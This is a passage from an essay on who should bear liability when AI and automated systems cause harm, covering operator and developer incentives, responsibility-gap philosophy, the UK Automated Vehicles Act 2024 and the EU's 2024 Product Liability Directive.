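Operators of AI systems often fail to meet these conditions. A doctor who does not know how often the system makes mistakes cannot judge how much a safer one is worth. Even if she knew the risk exactly, a doctor with only $20,000 would not pay much for the redesign, because it would reduce her average payment by only $160, from $200 to $40. An employed radiologist does not buy the software herself. Victims may also be unable to negotiate with the company, as Elaine Herzberg was with Uber before its car hit her.

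The reply is more persuasive when the liable party is a large organisation that chooses and pays for the system. A hospital group can ask for test results, compare products and refuse to buy the one that makes the most errors. But it still needs bargaining power, because a developer with few competitors may insist on a contract that leaves the risk with its customers.

Calabresi and Melamed also say that when nobody knows who the cheapest cost avoider is, the cost should go to whoever can most easily use the market to get the right party to take precautions, by persuasion or payment. For AI at work, that will often be the deployer, because it deals with both the developer and the staff. A hospital that has to pay for mistakes can demand better software or give radiologists more time, depending on which would prevent more harm, while a radiologist who has to pay can't arrange either.

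### Whether operators need a reason to stay alert

If only the developer is liable, the operator may stop taking care, as the doctor does in the example. Whether this is a loss depends on how much her care would add once the developer has redesigned the system.

If her care prevents a tenth of whatever risk remains, it reduces the chance of harm from 0.2% to 0.18%. That saves $200 a year, which is not worth $500 of effort. If she instead catches a kind of mistake that the redesign does not affect, she might still reduce the chance by 0.1 percentage points, saving $1,000 a year. The best result would then be for both of them to act, at a total cost of $4,500.

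The argument for keeping operators liable is therefore strongest when they know something the system does not, like the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County.

There is evidence that liability makes people more careful. In *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (2005), the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner criticises Calabresi for calling the negligence system irrational without studying how it worked. He cites later research suggesting that the system reduces accidents, including car accidents, partly through its effect on insurance premiums. He also disputes Calabresi's claim that workers' compensation, which pays injured workers without proof of fault, made workplaces much safer. He says it is unclear whether the scheme made any consistent difference, and that it may even have increased injuries by making workers less careful.

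This research covers ordinary drivers and workers, who do the job themselves. A driver who fears higher premiums can slow down or leave a bigger gap. A person who supervises a reliable machine has to stay attentive while nothing happens, and fear of a lawsuit may not make that possible. Posner mentions a related example from the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, about a man who is naturally "hasty and awkward". The law holds the man liable for his accidents, although the threat of liability cannot deter those he is unable to avoid. Most people may be similarly unable to avoid some accidents after watching a machine for several hours.

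Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment is closer to AI oversight, though it tested rewards rather than liability. Its results suggest that a similar threat or reward from an employer would help somewhat but would not make staff a reliable safeguard.

Liability can also encourage the wrong kind of care, such as defensive medicine, because the action that best protects an operator from blame is not always best for the person affected. And operators have reasons to be careful besides liability. A crash that kills the passengers usually kills the pilots too, and most nurses would be horrified to injure a patient whether or not anyone sued.

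### Dividing the cost

Splitting the damages between the doctor and the developer could give both a reason to act. In the version of the example where the doctor's care always reduces the chance of harm by 0.1 percentage points, her effort costs $500 and prevents $1,000 of harm on average, so she will take care only if she pays more than half of any damages. The redesign costs $3,000 and prevents $8,000 of harm on average, so the developer will act only if it pays more than 37.5%. Both will therefore act if the doctor's share is between 50% and 62.5%.

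That range is narrow, and courts usually divide liability by how badly each party behaved, which may not produce a split within it. A split of 67% to 33%, as in the Tesla verdict, would make the doctor take care, but the developer would have to spend $3,000 to save $2,640. The dollar amounts are invented, so the calculation does not show how Tesla responded, and it leaves out punitive damages.

A negligence rule could influence both the doctor and the developer without an exact split of liability. If each has to pay only after failing to take a precaution that was worth its cost, the doctor will take care and the developer will redesign the system. But neither has to pay for the harm that still happens, so the victim bears the loss.

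The rule also requires a court to recognise carelessness on both sides. Victims can fairly easily show that a doctor ignored a warning on a screen, but showing that a developer was careless is much harder. If victims can prove only the doctor's mistakes, she alone pays and becomes a liability sink, even though the rule looks balanced.

Holding operators liable is useful when they have effective control, can pay and would otherwise be careless. Bargaining can correct a poor liability rule if the liable party is a well-informed buyer. Shared liability is attractive when both sides can reduce the risk and victims can realistically sue both. If operators have little control and no say in what the organisation buys, liability will mostly punish them after the harm, not prevent it.

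### Accepting responsibility in advance

For victims, having a person explain what happened and accept responsibility for it may matter as much as money. These calculations leave that out, and an automatic payment from an insurer would not provide it.

Philosophers have discussed this mainly in relation to weapons. In 2007 Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by a fully autonomous weapon. If the officer who ordered its use were held responsible, that officer would sometimes have to answer for actions "over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

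Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible for everything that happens in a war, that punishing a robot would be pointless if it cannot suffer, and that blaming a person at random would be unfair. But they think he overlooked another option, which they call "blank check" responsibility. Before anyone uses the weapons, a person of high military or political standing could publicly agree to take responsibility for whatever the weapons do, in return for the prestige of a high office.

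Champagne and Tonkens argue that people can agree to connect a person to a harm that the person did not otherwise cause, just as they agree that the word "chair" refers to chairs. They admit that assigning responsibility without a causal link is close to scapegoating, but think that informed consent can make it fair. They do not endorse killer robots, and claim only that if an army uses them, someone can willingly accept responsibility.

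Their proposal is more convincing when responsibility means taking on duties than when it means being to blame. If I agree in advance to pay my brother's parking fines, I owe the money, but I am not to blame for how he parked. Similarly, a general could agree to pay compensation, explain an attack to the victims' families, or resign if something goes wrong. It is less clear that consent could make the general guilty of a decision nobody could have foreseen.

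It is a familiar idea that someone can be answerable for harm without being to blame for it. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would not blame the driver, but we would find it odd if he felt no more involved than a bystander. Kiener (2025) develops a puzzle about a lorry driver into a defence of "strict moral answerability", a duty to answer that does not depend on having done wrong. In *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, Kiener (2022) had earlier considered whether certain people could become responsible for harm caused by AI simply by communicating that they take responsibility for it.

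Having nobody to blame may also matter less than having no explanation of what went wrong. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022) discusses whether we should satisfy people's desire to blame someone after AI causes harm, or help them overcome it. Blame can help defend shared values, but blaming a person who could not have prevented the harm does little to defend them. An honest explanation is worth having even when nobody was at fault.

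The conditions under which someone consents also matter. A general who accepts a blank check presumably has long experience and could turn down the job. A newly hired loan officer may sign a job description that makes her responsible for the software's decisions. She may gain no prestige from it, know little about the software and badly need the salary. Her employer could claim that she accepted responsibility in advance, but most of what Champagne and Tonkens think makes the arrangement fair would be missing.

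### Meaningful human control

Other philosophers want responsibility to follow control. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published an influential account of "meaningful human control" over autonomous systems, which sets two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. The second, "tracing", requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person who understands both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for what it does.

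A car with nobody at the wheel could meet these conditions if it reliably stopped for pedestrians and someone at the company properly understood its limits. Adding a safety driver does not guarantee that a car meets them, because the driver's presence does not correct flaws in the software. Uber's test car had a safety driver, but it did not respond to an obvious reason to brake because its software was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

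If someone senior accepts responsibility for a system that nobody understands well enough, that person would answer for the harm under Champagne and Tonkens's consent standard. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would still consider the system outside meaningful human control, so on their account the organisation should redesign it or not use it. Control seems the better standard for deciding whether to deploy a system, because a person's consent to take responsibility does not make the system safer.

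In many organisations, the same person can have both control over an AI system and an incentive to understand it. A chief executive who accepts responsibility for the system can usually delay it, limit it or switch it off, so she controls the most important decision even though she never sees an individual case. She may also have money and a reputation to lose, which gives her a reason to find out how the system works. A junior employee who accepts the same responsibility lacks that power and usually has few assets to lose.

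Some philosophers doubt that the main problem is a shortage of people to blame. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, finds gaps in accountability and in "active responsibility" (roughly, the duty to see that things go well), but not in culpability. If they are right, naming one person may hide others who share the responsibility, and it matters more to give each of them a specific duty before anything goes wrong.

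### Britain's immunity for the user-in-charge

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is unusual because it removes criminal liability from the person in the driver's seat of a car that the government has authorised as self-driving. That person is the "user-in-charge" if the self-driving feature is on and they are in a position to take control but are not controlling the car. A user-in-charge does not commit an offence through the way the car drives, such as when it speeds or runs a red light.

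A company called the "authorised self-driving entity" takes general responsibility for keeping the car safe and legal when it drives itself. The Act requires the government to set rules designed to ensure that this company has a good reputation, is competent and is in "good financial standing". The financial requirement partly addresses Shavell's problem of defendants who cannot pay. If the car commits a traffic offence, the government can suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation without the company's agreement. This gives the company a reason to fix the software, as Calabresi would want.

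The user-in-charge keeps some duties. *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), from the road-safety group PACTS, lists maintenance, roadworthiness and taking back control when the car signals for it. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), also creates an offence of using an automated vehicle in an obviously dangerous state. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, or a person who tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to.

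Liability can return to the user-in-charge through a "transition demand", a timed request to take control. They keep their immunity until the time runs out. After that, they can again be liable for driving offences, even if they have not touched the wheel.

This is a handoff, but the Act sets much stricter conditions for it than Tesla or Uber met. As far as is reasonably practicable, the government's rules must ensure that:

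- anyone who may legally be the user-in-charge, including people with disabilities, can perceive the demand;
- they have long enough to prepare and take control;
- the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime;
- it gives another alert when the time is up;
- it deals safely with the situation if nobody takes over.

The Tempe car's last-moment alert would clearly fail the second condition.

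The Act also protects the user-in-charge in two ways if a handoff goes badly. If the car breaches the last requirement by not dealing safely with a user who fails to respond, the user can keep the immunity even after the time has run out. If the user takes over and an offence then results from something the car did earlier, they are not liable as long as they drove as well as could be expected of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". That phrase should allow a court to consider how suddenly they had to act.

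A user-in-charge may have trouble claiming the immunity. They must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended, and the best evidence will probably be in the car's data. The Act allows the government to require companies to share data, and it mentions public authorities, manufacturers and insurers as recipients, but not the person facing prosecution.

The immunity does not cover driver-assistance systems, so it excludes the people who must watch the automation and are most at risk of becoming moral crumple zones. Under the Act, a car only drives "autonomously" if no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". Autopilot requires constant monitoring, so a British driver in McGee's or Riad's position would have no immunity. Neither would a safety driver like Vasquez.

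The exclusion exists for good reason, because these systems still need a driver who watches the road, and immunity would remove one of the driver's reasons to do so. But the exclusion also lets a manufacturer keep the legal burden on drivers by selling a very capable system that formally requires supervision, instead of applying for authorisation.

We cannot yet tell whether the immunity makes roads safer. According to an August 2024 version of the Act, the immunity was not in force when the Act became law. It also protects nobody until the government has authorised a car.

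### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets people claim compensation from the maker of a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. It helps victims sue someone other than the operator but, unlike the British Act, does not protect the operator.

The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have meant from the 10th onward. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed this to "after 8 December", and the correction appeared in the EU's Official Journal in May 2026. EU countries also had until 9 December to adopt laws implementing the Directive, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

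Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026). This may happen fairly soon for AI systems that change often. Where product-safety rules do not define a substantial modification, an update counts as one only if it changes the product in a way the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee and also increases the risk or creates a new hazard.

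DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) reports that the Directive expressly includes software as a product and that its introductory text treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. This removes an obstacle that patients in England still face under the 1987 Act. The Directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Victims still have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but the Directive makes this easier. If their claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove, for example because the technology is complex. The company can try to rebut these presumptions, and it can still argue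 that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time.

One provision that affects how blame is divided between a human and a machine requires courts to consider a product's "reasonably foreseeable use" when deciding whether it is defective. A developer that knows busy doctors will skim its warnings may therefore find it harder to defend a design that relies on doctors reading every word.

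Under the Directive, a third party's mistake does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim. If a defective AI system misses a tumour and a radiologist carelessly misses it too, the patient can claim full compensation from the maker. In the Key Largo case, by contrast, the driver's share of the fault reduced what Tesla had to pay in ordinary damages. The Directive does allow a court to reduce the amount if the injured person was at fault, so a careless driver who injures himself could receive less.

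In the EU, companies cannot use a contract to limit their liability to the injured person, so a licence that leaves all final decisions to doctors, like the one that helped HeartWise in Alabama, would not by itself defeat a patient's claim. The maker could still use its instructions to argue that the system was safe when used as a second opinion and therefore not defective.

In the invented example, the Directive would bring the outcome closer to the row in which the developer is liable, making the redesign more likely. But it does not cover refused loans, property that people use only for work, or any data they use for work.

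The operator can still end up paying. The victim keeps the right to sue a doctor for negligence under national law, and a maker that has paid compensation may recover some of it from the doctor or the hospital if national law allows. A doctor with few assets would not be worth suing, but her insurer might be.

The hospital is not liable under the Directive just because it used the system. It would have to count as a manufacturer, for instance by developing the software for its own use, or by substantially modifying it and then putting it into service. A hospital that buys a product and gives its radiologists too little time to check the results does neither, so a patient who wants to hold it responsible for that decision has to rely on national law.
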